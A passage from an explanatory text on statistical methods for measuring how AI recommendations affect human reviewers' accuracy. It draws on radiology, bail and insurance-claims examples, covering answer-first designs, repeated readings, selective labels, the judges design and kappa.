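The AI's display, which put a red triangle beside any finding whose AI confidence reached 60%, provides a further check. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below that cut-off and 48% of those just above it. The answer-first group reported 25% and 40%. Since that group rarely revised its answers, much of its increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The larger increase in the other group is better evidence that the triangles influenced what radiologists reported.

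Radiologists who answered first relied less on the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most dependable reference answers, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for the other group. Overall accuracy was almost the same (90% and 91%), and both groups did worse than the AI alone (94%). The answer-first group took no longer on average, but found the AI less useful and was less likely to want a colleague's opinion after disagreeing with it. That last effect could be a problem for an office that relies on disagreements to send claims for a second look.

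Some, but not all, other experiments also found effects of order. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they use an AI's advice. Taken together, the techniques reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but people preferred other designs to the ones that improved their performance. Fogliato and colleagues mention a similar earlier experiment of their own in which asking first made no detectable difference.

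Part of the effect may come from the order of information rather than from commitment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of a product influenced people's ratings more when they read it before customer reviews than after. The customer reviews had the same influence in either position. A reviewer who has already studied the file may therefore give the recommendation less weight, even if they haven't recorded an answer.

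Whether reduced reliance is good depends on the reviewer. Y gave way to the model on 200 claims, rightly on 180 and wrongly on 20. Suppose that having to record an answer first halves both numbers. Y then gets 710 + 90 + 50 = 850 claims right instead of 930, so the office loses 80 correct decisions by trying to measure Y's independence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves the question open for accountants too, because recording an estimate might either protect them from bad advice or make them stick to their own mistake.

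It is safer to ask the reviewer first on only a random sample of claims. The sample provides estimates of D(0), and comparing final agreement on the sample with final agreement on the other claims shows how much asking first changes decisions.

### Reading the same cases twice

Instead of asking for two answers within minutes, researchers can separate them by several weeks. The reader who judges a case without AI then has no recommendation to wait for, and may have forgotten the first answer by the time of the second. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran this design alongside two others, with 227 professional radiologists in total:

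- 159 radiologists read different chest X-rays with and without AI. No one saw the same case twice, so memory could not interfere, but the researchers could not compare two answers to one case.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Each case appeared once under every combination of AI and clinical history, present or absent.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. They couldn't remember the AI's advice during the unaided reading, because they hadn't seen it yet.

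The second design depends on reviewers forgetting what they saw earlier, and the researchers checked whether they did. Radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This is good evidence that two weeks was long enough to forget those 60 X-rays, but a claims reviewer might remember an unusual file for much longer.

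Some studies leave much less time between the two judgments. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists judged 100 brain scans twice within the same week, with and without the model's prediction. They always worked without it first, so that they could not recall it. But they might have remembered their own first answers and stuck to them, which would make the model look less influential.

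### Which reading should come first?

Any fixed order mixes the effect of AI with the effect of seeing a case again, as Martin (2026) points out in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* about the third design above. A longer gap between readings doesn't solve this. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers worked without AI first and with it a month later, so any practice they gained in between would count as a benefit of the AI.

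Randomising the order separates the two effects, but allows advice from an aided first reading to affect the unaided reading that follows. Let *e* be the AI's effect on accuracy, *p* the effect of reading a case for the second time, and *c* the improvement in an unaided reading from remembering the AI's advice. The difference between aided and unaided accuracy is then

- e + p for people who read unaided first
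- e − p − c for people who read with AI first
- e − c/2 on average, if half the readers follow each order.

If the AI effect is 6 points and the practice effect *p* and memory effect *c* are 2 points each, the two orders give estimates of 8 and 2, which average to 5. Averaging removes the practice effect but leaves half the memory effect. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* relies on this kind of balancing. Its three radiologists read 50 scans twice with no fixed gap, and either version was equally likely to come first. Without a fixed gap, *c* could be large.

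The knee X-ray experiment shows how much the order can matter. When Baltay and colleagues scored the 27 clearest images against a radiologist panel's answers, the odds of a right answer were 0.763 times as high in the second session as in the first, equivalent to a fall from 80% right to about 75%. The students may have been bored. The AI multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.185. If everyone had worked unaided first, the odds with AI would have been 1.185 × 0.763 = 0.90 times the odds without it, and the AI would have appeared to do harm. The decline between sessions did not appear when the researchers used the library's labels, so its size is uncertain. They found no sign that the effect of AI depended on the session, but that test is weak with 51 people. Another 17 students did not return for the second session, a common problem with long gaps.

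The same experiment also allows a rare comparison of the two methods. After seeing the AI's answer, students changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points across 2,550 diagnoses. Comparing the AI session with the session without AI gave the same average effect. Both estimates could be too low, however, because students answered first throughout the AI session and may have stuck to those answers.

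For individual claims, repeated reading is less convincing, because occasion noise changes some decisions between readings even without AI. This noise can also mislead an office about who benefits. Suppose 100 reviewers are all right 80% of the time, and each judges 50 claims without the model and then with it, but the model has no effect. By chance, nearly one in five will score 74% or less the first time. This group will average 80% the second time and appear to have gained at least six points, so a manager might conclude that the model helps weak reviewers most. Martin avoids this problem in the data from Agarwal and colleagues by measuring each radiologist's ability on cases other than the one used to measure the gain. Less accurate radiologists still gained more once he compared people whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects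 of AI assistance on radiologists*, an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists, did not find that unaided performance consistently predicted the benefit.

Finally, a person's unaided decision in an experiment may differ from the one they would make at work. Agarwal and colleagues came fairly close to normal conditions. Most of their participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The participants used an interface similar to their usual one and were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers. An office could repeat the experiment on closed claims, with the same limitation. It could hardly use live ones, because a claimant can't wait a month for a second reading.

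### Treating the unaided answer as hidden

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to estimate reliance when people see the advice immediately and never record a first answer. Its model assumes that people still form their own answer, which the researcher can't see, and then either keep it or switch to the advice.

The method starts with cases that people judge without AI. From these it estimates each person's ability *a*, each case's difficulty *d*, and how strongly the case separates able people from less able ones, *s*. The probability θ that this person gets this case right alone follows from

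log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × a − d.

With a = 1, s = 1 and d = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.4 and θ is about 0.6. (Models of this kind come from educational testing, and researchers also use them to score raters without an answer key.)

The same person then judges an equally difficult case with advice. In the model, the hidden answer is right with probability θ and is otherwise a random choice among the wrong options. The person keeps the hidden answer if it matches the advice, and otherwise switches to the advice with probability α.

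When the advice is right, a person can reach the right final answer in two ways. They may have had it already, which has probability θ. Or they may have had a wrong answer and switched, which has probability (1 − θ) × α. These possibilities exclude each other, so

probability of a right final answer = θ + (1 − θ)α.

Suppose people with θ = 0.6 give the right final answer in 90% of cases where the advice is right. Then

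α = (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

They switched in three quarters of the cases where they would have been wrong alone. A third of their correct final answers (0.3/0.9) came from switching.

When the advice is wrong, the person ends up right only if they start with the right answer and keep it, which has probability θ(1 − α). If α is still 0.75, that probability is 0.15, down from 0.6 without help.

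The formula for α is the same as the one for the persuasion rate and rests on the same assumption that nobody is pushed away from the advice. The model adds a separate θ for each person and case, so researchers can also estimate how α varies. They need enough data for both parts. If the 60% and the 90% each came from 100 cases, the 95% margin of error on α would be about 16 percentage points either way.

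A single α is often too simple. Y's α, for example, would be 0.95 on claims the model got right and 0.33 on claims it got wrong. Tejeda and colleagues account for some of this variation by estimating a separate α for each combination of three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three versions of the AI. When advice is on the screen, the person's unaided confidence is hidden too, so their model has to estimate it from θ.

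### Checking the estimates against recorded first answers

The researchers tested the method by running the same task in two ways. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and aeroplane. Sixty people saw the AI's advice immediately on 192 images and worked without it on another 64. A separate group of 75 always answered first and then saw the advice. Each person worked with one of three AIs. On average, one was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate.

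| AI | Accuracy with advice shown at once | Accuracy when answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| About as accurate | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate | 68% | 65% |

The researchers found no evidence that the order affected accuracy. This doesn't contradict the veterinary result, since accuracy barely differed there either. When people defer to advice less often, they miss some good advice and avoid some bad advice, and the two effects can cancel out.

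The more important test compares the α inferred for the first group with how often the second group actually switched. In both groups, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had the more accurate AI. Some of the rates differed, and the model somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped on images held back from the fitting.

Because the groups contained different people, this comparison supports the estimates for groups of similar decisions but can't establish that the model estimated any individual's hidden answer correctly. It also uses recorded first answers as the standard. If people are less willing to switch after committing to an answer, that standard understates how often they would otherwise switch.

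The method requires data that most offices lack. Someone has to judge some of the cases without the model, and several people have to judge each case before anyone can estimate its difficulty. In the experiment, a typical image had unaided answers from 15 people, but an insurance claim usually has one reviewer. The method also assumes that people of similar ability would tend to give the same answer to the same case, but two equally good claims reviewers may tend to make quite different mistakes.

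The task was also unusually favourable. The images showed familiar things such as dogs, so people could tell when one was too distorted for them to recognise, and they learned the right answer after every trial. Their switching strategies beat between 87% and 97% of randomly generated ones. Reviewers with a poorer sense of their own ability, or no feedback, might switch in ways that three levels of confidence don't capture.

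### Later models

One way to avoid needing many answers to each case is to predict the unaided decision from the facts in the file. Li, Lu and Yin (2024) did this in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, with 202 people who used six facts, including age and blood glucose, to judge whether a patient had diabetes. The researchers used the decisions of 53 people who worked without AI to estimate how much weight people give to each fact, then modelled advice as a change in those weights. Unlike the switching model, their model allows for people who distrust the AI and move away from its advice.

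The model for unaided decisions predicted about 67% of them correctly. That accuracy may be enough for studying averages, but it is too low for judging individual decisions. If an auditor used such predictions as D(0), a reviewer who had ignored every recommendation would appear to have changed about a third of their decisions.

With immediate advice, the full model predicted 80.0% of final decisions, compared with 76.8% for the best of the other methods. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's estimates of the hidden answers are correct. The switching model, for instance, predicts that people will be right 90% of the time when the advice is right whether θ is 0.6 and α is 0.75 or θ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, so only unaided decisions can distinguish the two cases.

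An average α can also hide differences between reviewers. If half an office never switches and the other half always does, the average over equal numbers of disagreements is 0.5, the same as if everyone switched half the time. A warning about over-reliance might help only those who always switch. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the population as a mixture of types with different patterns of reliance, and estimates the types from limited data. This approach predicted people's decisions better than the methods it was compared with.

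Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, refined the switching model and applied it to the original photographs and to professional sonar analysts, who had advice from two people and an AI when deciding whether an image showed a mine. They report that fairly simple models can predict the analysts' behaviour. They also use their models to assess whether differences between people or between images matter more. An office would want to know this before retraining anyone, because if most of the variation in switching comes from the claims, replacing Y with another reviewer may change little.

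## Judging decisions whose outcomes are only partly seen

Knowing both D(0) and D(1) would show how much the model changed a reviewer's decision, but scoring either decision still requires T, the correct answer. In some review tasks, the decision determines whether anyone learns T. A judge who releases an arrested person finds out whether police rearrest them before trial, but if the judge detains them, nobody finds out what they would have done if released.

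These are selective outcomes, which computer scientists usually call selective labels, the term Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) use in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the problem outside the courts, in patients who have survived a cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. An insurer has the same problem if it audits the claims it pays but never rechecks the ones it rejects.

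### Why the visible cases mislead

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, releasing 700 people and detaining 300. Police later rearrest 140 of the 700. The judge can err by releasing someone whom police then rearrest (a missed risk) or by detaining someone who would have avoided rearrest (a needless detention).

The judge missed 140 risks. There could have been anywhere from 0 to 300 needless detentions, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range.

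Scoring judges only on the people they release can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and police rearrest 140. A second judge releases only 100 of 1,000 similar people, and police rearrest 5. The visible error rates are 20% and 5%, so the second judge looks better. But the first judge's record shows that at least 560 of every 1,000 such people avoid rearrest when released, and the second judge released only 95 of them. The second judge must therefore have detained at least 465 people needlessly. Adding the 5 rearrests gives an error rate of at least 47%, while the first judge's is at most 44%, even if all 300 detentions were needless.

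Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar files can also give the wrong error rate, because the judge's reasons for detaining them may not be in the file. Suppose this assumption implies that police would have rearrested 20% of the 300 detained people. The judge then detained 240 people needlessly and has an error rate of 38%. But if the true figure is 60%, because the judge noticed signs of danger in court that nobody recorded, only 120 detentions were needless and the error rate is 26%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results by assuming that the recorded facts account for who ends up with a visible outcome. When the judge may have seen more than the records contain, it offers only bounds.

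### Finding the change in error without the error rate

A trial that shows a judge the recommendation in randomly chosen cases solves part of this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) proved that such a trial can measure the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, even though it can't measure either rate.

Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without a risk score, with the results above, and another 1,000 with it. With the score, the judge releases 650 people, and police rearrest 110 of them. Let *g* be the share of all arrested people who would avoid rearrest if released. Nobody knows *g*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people is either released or needlessly detained, so

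share needlessly detained = g − share released who avoid rearrest.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested (missed risks) | 14% | 11% | −3 |
| Released, avoided rearrest | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Needlessly detained | g − 56% | g − 54% | +2 |
| Total error | g − 42% | g − 43% | −1 |

The unknown *g* cancels when we subtract one column from the other. If *g* is 60%, total error falls from 18% to 17%, and if *g* is 80%, it falls from 38% to 37%.

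The visible cases would again have been misleading, because the rearrest rate among released people fell from 20% to 16.9%, which makes the score look more useful than it was. If the judge had instead released 600 people when using the score and police had rearrested 100 of them, the visible rate would have fallen a little further, to 16.7%. But missed risks would have fallen by 4 points while needless detentions rose by 6, so the judge would have made more mistakes with the score than without it.

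Whether a one-point fall in total error is worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless detention is *c* times as bad as a missed risk, the score changes total harm by −3 + 2*c*. The score therefore reduces harm if *c* is below 1.5 and increases it if *c* is above 1.5. Someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person is twice as bad as releasing someone who gets rearrested should reject the score on these figures.

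The figures are also less certain than the table suggests. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% margin of error on the change in total error is about 6 points either way. The court would need roughly 78,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of one point.

### What the subtraction assumes

The method requires randomly choosing which cases come with the recommendation. The judge's decisions don't have to be random or explainable from the file, which is a major advantage because judges respond to things that nobody writes down.

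The method requires that the recommendation affect outcomes only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example where this fails: a judge tells an arrested person about their score, which changes how the person behaves. The share *g* would then differ between the two groups and would not cancel.

The method could also go wrong in Dane County because Ben-Michael and colleagues considered only whether the judge imposed cash bail, and set aside release conditions such as monitoring or drug tests. The recommendation also covered the level of supervision, according to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the trial's final report. If judges who saw the recommendation ordered closer supervision for some released people, and this prevented rearrests, the improvement would wrongly be counted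 as the result of better choices about whom to release.

Finally, the method assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who sees it in half of all hearings might learn its patterns and apply them in the other half, which would make the two groups too similar. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. An earlier analysis of the trial found no such carry-over, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that its researchers conceded the test may have been too weak. Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomising case by case gives biased estimates of the effect of always using an algorithm if people gradually come to trust it too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when it is reliable.

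### What happened in Dane County

The PNAS analysis, presented as an illustration based on interim data, covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The choice was between cash bail and release on a signature, so the equivalent of needless detention is requiring cash bail when a signature would have been enough. Some people pay the bail and go free, but their behaviour afterwards does not show what they would have done if released on a signature.

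In the published counts, agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points almost entirely because the judge chose different people for cash bail. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of hearings without the score and 25.6% with it. With the score, the judge imposed cash bail more often when the formula recommended it (51.6%, up from 43.3%) and less often when the formula recommended a signature (11.4%, down from 14.9%).

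The number of releases hardly changed, so the score could have improved accuracy only by helping the judge choose better whom to release. Each time a safe person was released instead of a risky one, there would have been one fewer missed risk and one fewer needless cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in missed risks, needless cash bail or total error, either overall or within groups by race and sex.

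That is evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one. If police rearrested about a quarter of the people released on a signature, roughly the rate in the whole sample, a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Adjusting for the facts of each case, as the researchers did, should narrow it somewhat. The researchers also searched for the best rule for when to show the score, based on the risk levels it assigned. The best one they found would show the score only for people with many risk factors, and would cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

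The full trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed people for two years, had a similar result. Griffin and colleagues report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. These figures include everyone, whatever bail they got, so they measure the score's effect on crime, not the accuracy of the judges' decisions. Judges did respond to the score. For people in the second-highest of six risk levels for new crime, they ordered release on a signature in 45% of cases with the score and 58% without it. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score didn't predict behaviour well in Dane County and that bail did little to deter misconduct.

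### Why the score alone gets only a range

A county might also ask whether to set bail by the formula alone. No group in the trial had bail set this way, but researchers know what the formula recommended in every case, so they can compare each recommendation with the judge's decision.

In the invented example, suppose the formula recommended detaining 150 of the 700 people released by the judge who worked without the score, and that police rearrested 45 of those 150. Following the formula would have avoided 45 missed risks but added 105 needless detentions, which makes 60 more mistakes than the judge made. Suppose it also recommended releasing 50 of the 300 people whom this judge detained. Whether police would have rearrested them is unknown. If police would have rearrested none of them, the formula makes 50 fewer mistakes on them than the judge, and if police would have rearrested all 50,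 it makes 50 more. Cases on which the formula and the judge agree don't affect the difference, so over the 1,000 cases the formula makes between 10 and 110 more mistakes than the judge.

Here the whole range favours the judge, so we can draw a conclusion despite the missing outcomes. But the conclusion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless detention is *c* times as bad as a missed risk, the formula does between 55*c* − 45 and 105*c* + 5 units more harm than the judge. Both ends are positive if *c* is above about 0.82. For a smaller *c*, the range includes zero, so we can't tell from these data which does less harm. No value of *c* puts the whole range in the formula's favour.

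The Dane County results follow the same pattern. Without seeing the formula's recommendation, the judge released 195 people on a signature for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended a signature. Even if all 89 would have avoided rearrest, the formula alone would have imposed needless cash bail on more people than the judge did, as long as more than 89 of the 195 avoided rearrest. At a rearrest rate of about a quarter, around 146 of the 195 would have avoided it.

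Ben-Michael and colleagues confirmed that the formula alone would impose significantly more needless cash bail. After allowing for chance, they found that the judge alone was clearly preferable to the formula if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Below that, the result was ambiguous, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any weighting they tried. They write in their abstract that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance". That claim is stronger than their rearrest result supports if both mistakes are equally bad. The evidence against the formula is stronger for missed court dates and violent crime, because the 2024 version of the paper reports that the formula produces significantly more total error for those outcomes.

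The same calculation works for any algorithm that researchers can run on the old cases. When they applied it to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, the model also imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 saw only the facts that go into the risk score, so this is a poor test of what a current model with the full file could do.

### Reviewers who receive cases at random

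Many organisations can't randomise recommendations but do assign cases to reviewers more or less at random, for instance to whoever is on duty. The unknown that cancelled when comparing two groups of cases then also cancels when comparing two reviewers.

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Their data cover about 4.7 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. Outcomes are only partly seen because patients diagnosed with pneumonia normally get antibiotics, after which it is often impossible to tell whether they had it. Patients who have pneumonia but go home undiagnosed usually develop clear symptoms, so the researchers counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient got a pneumonia diagnosis within the next 10 days.

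For each radiologist, they therefore know the diagnosis rate and the miss rate, both as shares of all the radiologist's patients. The share of correct diagnoses is the share of patients with pneumonia minus the miss rate, so

false alarms = diagnosis rate + miss rate − share of patients with pneumonia.

If cases arrive at random, the last term is the same for every radiologist. We can then tell which of two radiologists has more false alarms, and by how much, without knowing how common pneumonia is. The table compares four invented radiologists, with false alarms calculated from the researchers' estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia.

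| Radiologist | Diagnosis rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Skill compared with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | |
| L | 12.0% | 1.5% | 8.4% | Lower |
| M | 8.5% | 1.8% | 5.2% | Lower |
| N | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% | Unclear |

L and M both miss more sick patients and raise more false alarms than K. A different threshold can't explain that, because moving it only trades one kind of mistake for the other. If radiologists can be ranked by skill, K must be better than L and M at telling sick patients from healthy ones. N misses fewer sick patients than K but raises more false alarms, so N may have K's skill and a lower threshold. To rank N, we would need to assume a shape for the relation between the two kinds of mistake, such as the one implied by d′'s bell curves.

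In the real data, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile in 12.3%. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, so radiologists must have differed in skill.

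Chan and colleagues fitted a model much like the one behind d′, but measured skill by the correlation between the radiologist's signal, or impression of the case, and the patient's true condition. This correlation averaged 0.85, and ran from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The radiologists' thresholds implied that, on average, they treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.60 to 7.91.

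Differences in skill explain why the radiologists who diagnosed the most patients also missed the most cases. If misses are much worse than false alarms, a less skilled radiologist should diagnose more patients as a precaution, but will still miss some whom a better radiologist would catch. In the model, giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them the same view of how much worse misses are than false alarms would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates.

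Chan and colleagues calculate that imposing even the best single threshold on all radiologists could do more harm than leaving them alone, because it would stop the weaker ones from compensating for their poor signal. A manager who saw diagnosis rates of 9% and 12% could therefore make results worse by standardising them. Improving skill would help much more. Combining the signals of two randomly paired radiologists would close at most 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. This is an upper limit because it assumes that their mistakes are independent.

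The ranking depends on patients being randomly assigned to radiologists. Radiologists usually read whatever arrives during their shift, so the researchers compared those working at the same place and time. The 77 patient and X-ray order characteristics they checked strongly predicted whether a patient got a diagnosis but only weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. Small imbalances remained across all 104 sites, but at the 44 sites where patients' ages were balanced between radiologists, imbalances in the other characteristics were negligible too. The link between diagnosing more and missing more was even stronger at those 44 sites.

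The miss rates are less certain. They leave out patients who returned to a hospital outside the system and include patients who developed pneumonia after the first visit. The researchers used the model to correct for these later cases, and they got similar results when they kept only patients who relied heavily on the system's hospitals. The ordering physician also influences the diagnosis, so "skill" here includes how well a radiologist communicates.

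A claims office that assigns files at random could rank its reviewers in the same way if it learned the truth about every claim they paid. The ranking would be based on their final decisions, which they made with the model's help, so X and Y would still rank equally.

### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Researchers have also long used random assignment to learn about the people whom only a strict judge would detain, an approach economists call the judges design. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

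Suppose a lenient judge is randomly assigned 1,000 people and releases 800, and police rearrest 160 of them. A strict judge, randomly assigned another 1,000, releases 700, and police rearrest 144. The usual conclusion is that the strict judge detained 100 more people, 16 of whom police would have rearrested if released. The county might decide that a 16% risk of rearrest doesn't justify detaining someone.

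This conclusion assumes that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would, plus another 100. This is the monotonicity assumption again, applied to judges instead of recommendations. It holds if both judges rank people by risk in the same order and differ only in how much risk they accept before detaining someone. If they differ in skill, they will rank people differently.

Suppose the strict judge would detain 130 people whom the lenient judge would release, and release 30 whom the lenient judge would detain. If released, 40 of the 130 and 24 of the 30 would be rearrested. The totals are the same as before, since 800 − 130 + 30 = 700 and 160 − 40 + 24 = 144. But the people whom only the strict judge would detain have a risk of 40/130, or 31%, about twice the estimate. The estimate is too low because the 24 rearrests among the people whom only the strict judge would release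 offset much of the reduction from the additional detentions.

The usual method, applied to the pneumonia data, implies that diagnosing patients, and so giving them antibiotics, makes them more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. Chan and colleagues could reject that result because it is absurd, but an error in an estimate of 16% would not be obvious. The data also passed the standard informal checks of monotonicity, which test whether radiologists who diagnose more patients overall also do so within groups defined by recorded facts, such as age. Those checks can't detect disagreement between radiologists about which of two similar-looking patients is sick.

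Weaker versions of the assumption allow some disagreement as long as it averages out across judges. These fail too in Chan and colleagues' results, because radiologists' skill was systematically related to how often they diagnosed. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows in theory how the weaker version can fail in court when judges observe and interpret evidence differently. Anyone using the judges design should therefore have reason to believe that the reviewers are about equally skilled, or at least that their skill is unrelated to how strict they are.

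### When the right decision depends on both outcomes

So far, cash bail has counted as correct whenever police would have rearrested the person after release on a signature. One can object that it is pointless if police would have rearrested them anyway. There are four kinds of people:

| Rearrested after release on a signature? | Rearrested after cash bail? | How the PNAS method scores cash bail | What cash bail achieves |
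|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Needless | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Correct | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Correct | Prevents a rearrest |
| No | Yes | Needless | Causes a rearrest |

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which seems to matter a great deal in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people arrested there would misbehave after release on a signature but not after, for example, low cash bail. If police would rearrest about a quarter of people released on a signature, only around one in five "correct" cash bail decisions prevents any misbehaviour. The PNAS score is therefore a poor measure of how much good a judge's decisions do, though it is still a fair test of how well the judge predicts behaviour after release, which is also what the formula is designed to predict.

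Scoring the four kinds of people separately would answer the objection, but nobody can observe the same person both released on a signature and assigned cash bail. The data therefore give only a range for the size of each group, for the same reason they give only a range for persuaded cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that finding the exact sizes requires an assumption such as monotonicity, which here would mean that cash bail never causes a rearrest.

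Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out which scores can take unseen outcomes into account and still be calculated. A counterfactual loss is a penalty that depends on what would have happened under the other options as well as on what did happen. They proved that data can rank decision rules by such a loss only if it is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate penalties, each depending on the decision and one of the possible outcomes. (It may also include any term that the decision doesn't affect.)

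An additive loss requires only the rate of each outcome under each option, which researchers can estimate from the people who got that option. A loss is not additive if killing a patient who would have survived untreated counts as worse than failing to save one who needed treatment. To calculate that loss, researchers need to know how many patients fall into each combination of outcomes with and without treatment.

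If there are only two options, every additive counterfactual loss ranks decision rules in the same order as some ordinary loss that depends only on what happened. Suppose a county wants to penalise judges who choose between cash bail and release on a signature when the other option would have turned out better. It can get the same ranking by changing the weights on the visible outcomes.

With three options, a counterfactual loss can change which of two options ranks higher even when the outcomes of both stay the same. Suppose a judge can release someone, release them under supervision, or detain them, and detention prevents all crime. A crime adds 100 to the loss, detention adds 27, and each option milder than the one chosen adds 10 if it would have led to no crime. In two groups of people, 60% would commit no crime if released, so release has an average loss of 40 per person. In the first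 group, supervision makes no difference, so detention has an average loss of 27 + 6 + 6 = 39. In the second group, 90% would commit no crime under supervision, so detention has an average loss of 27 + 6 + 9 = 42. Detention is therefore slightly better than release in the first group and slightly worse in the second. An ordinary loss would have to rank the two options the same way in both groups, because release leads to the same crime rate in both, and so does detention.

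Some statisticians reject altogether losses that depend on what might have happened, arguing that they lead to incoherent preferences and perhaps even to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave a person worse off. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the contradictions arise only if preferences are defined over realised outcomes alone. If preferences cover everything that would have happened under each option, they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. That seems a good answer to the objection, though it doesn't help anyone observe the missing outcomes.

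The greater difficulty for bail is that Koch and Imai's result assumes decisions are as good as random among people with the same recorded facts. The PNAS method requires only a random choice of when to show the recommendation. Judges who respond to what they see in the courtroom violate the stronger assumption. A county could guarantee it by drawing lots to decide who gets cash bail, but then judges would no longer be making the decisions.

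## Scoring reviewers when no correct answers are available

Methods for selective outcomes require someone to learn the correct answer in at least some cases. If nobody does, an office can only compare reviewers with one another, and how useful that comparison is depends on why the correct answers are missing.

Sometimes a question has a correct answer that nobody can find out. For example, a claimant either was or was not in too much pain to work last March, but there may be no record that shows which.

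Sometimes the correct answer is known only much later, as when a fraud investigation takes two years. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends waiting for that answer and scoring against it, at least for a subset of cases. But by then the office may have a different model and different reviewers, so it may still want a provisional score in the meantime.

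Sometimes the question is partly about values. Whether a traveller took "reasonable care" of a stolen bag depends on how much care one thinks people owe their insurer, so two reviewers can agree on every fact and still decide differently without either making a mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who accept nearly every claim will agree on nearly every claim, even if neither opens a file. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

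κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each rejected the same share of cases as they actually did but chose those cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

Suppose two reviewers work separately and make unrelated mistakes, and each is right on 90% of claims whichever answer is correct. Both are right on 81% of claims and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The table gives their kappa on two batches.

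| | Half the claims are invalid | 5% of the claims are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Share each reviewer rejects | 50% | 14% |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.14² + 0.86² = 75.9% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

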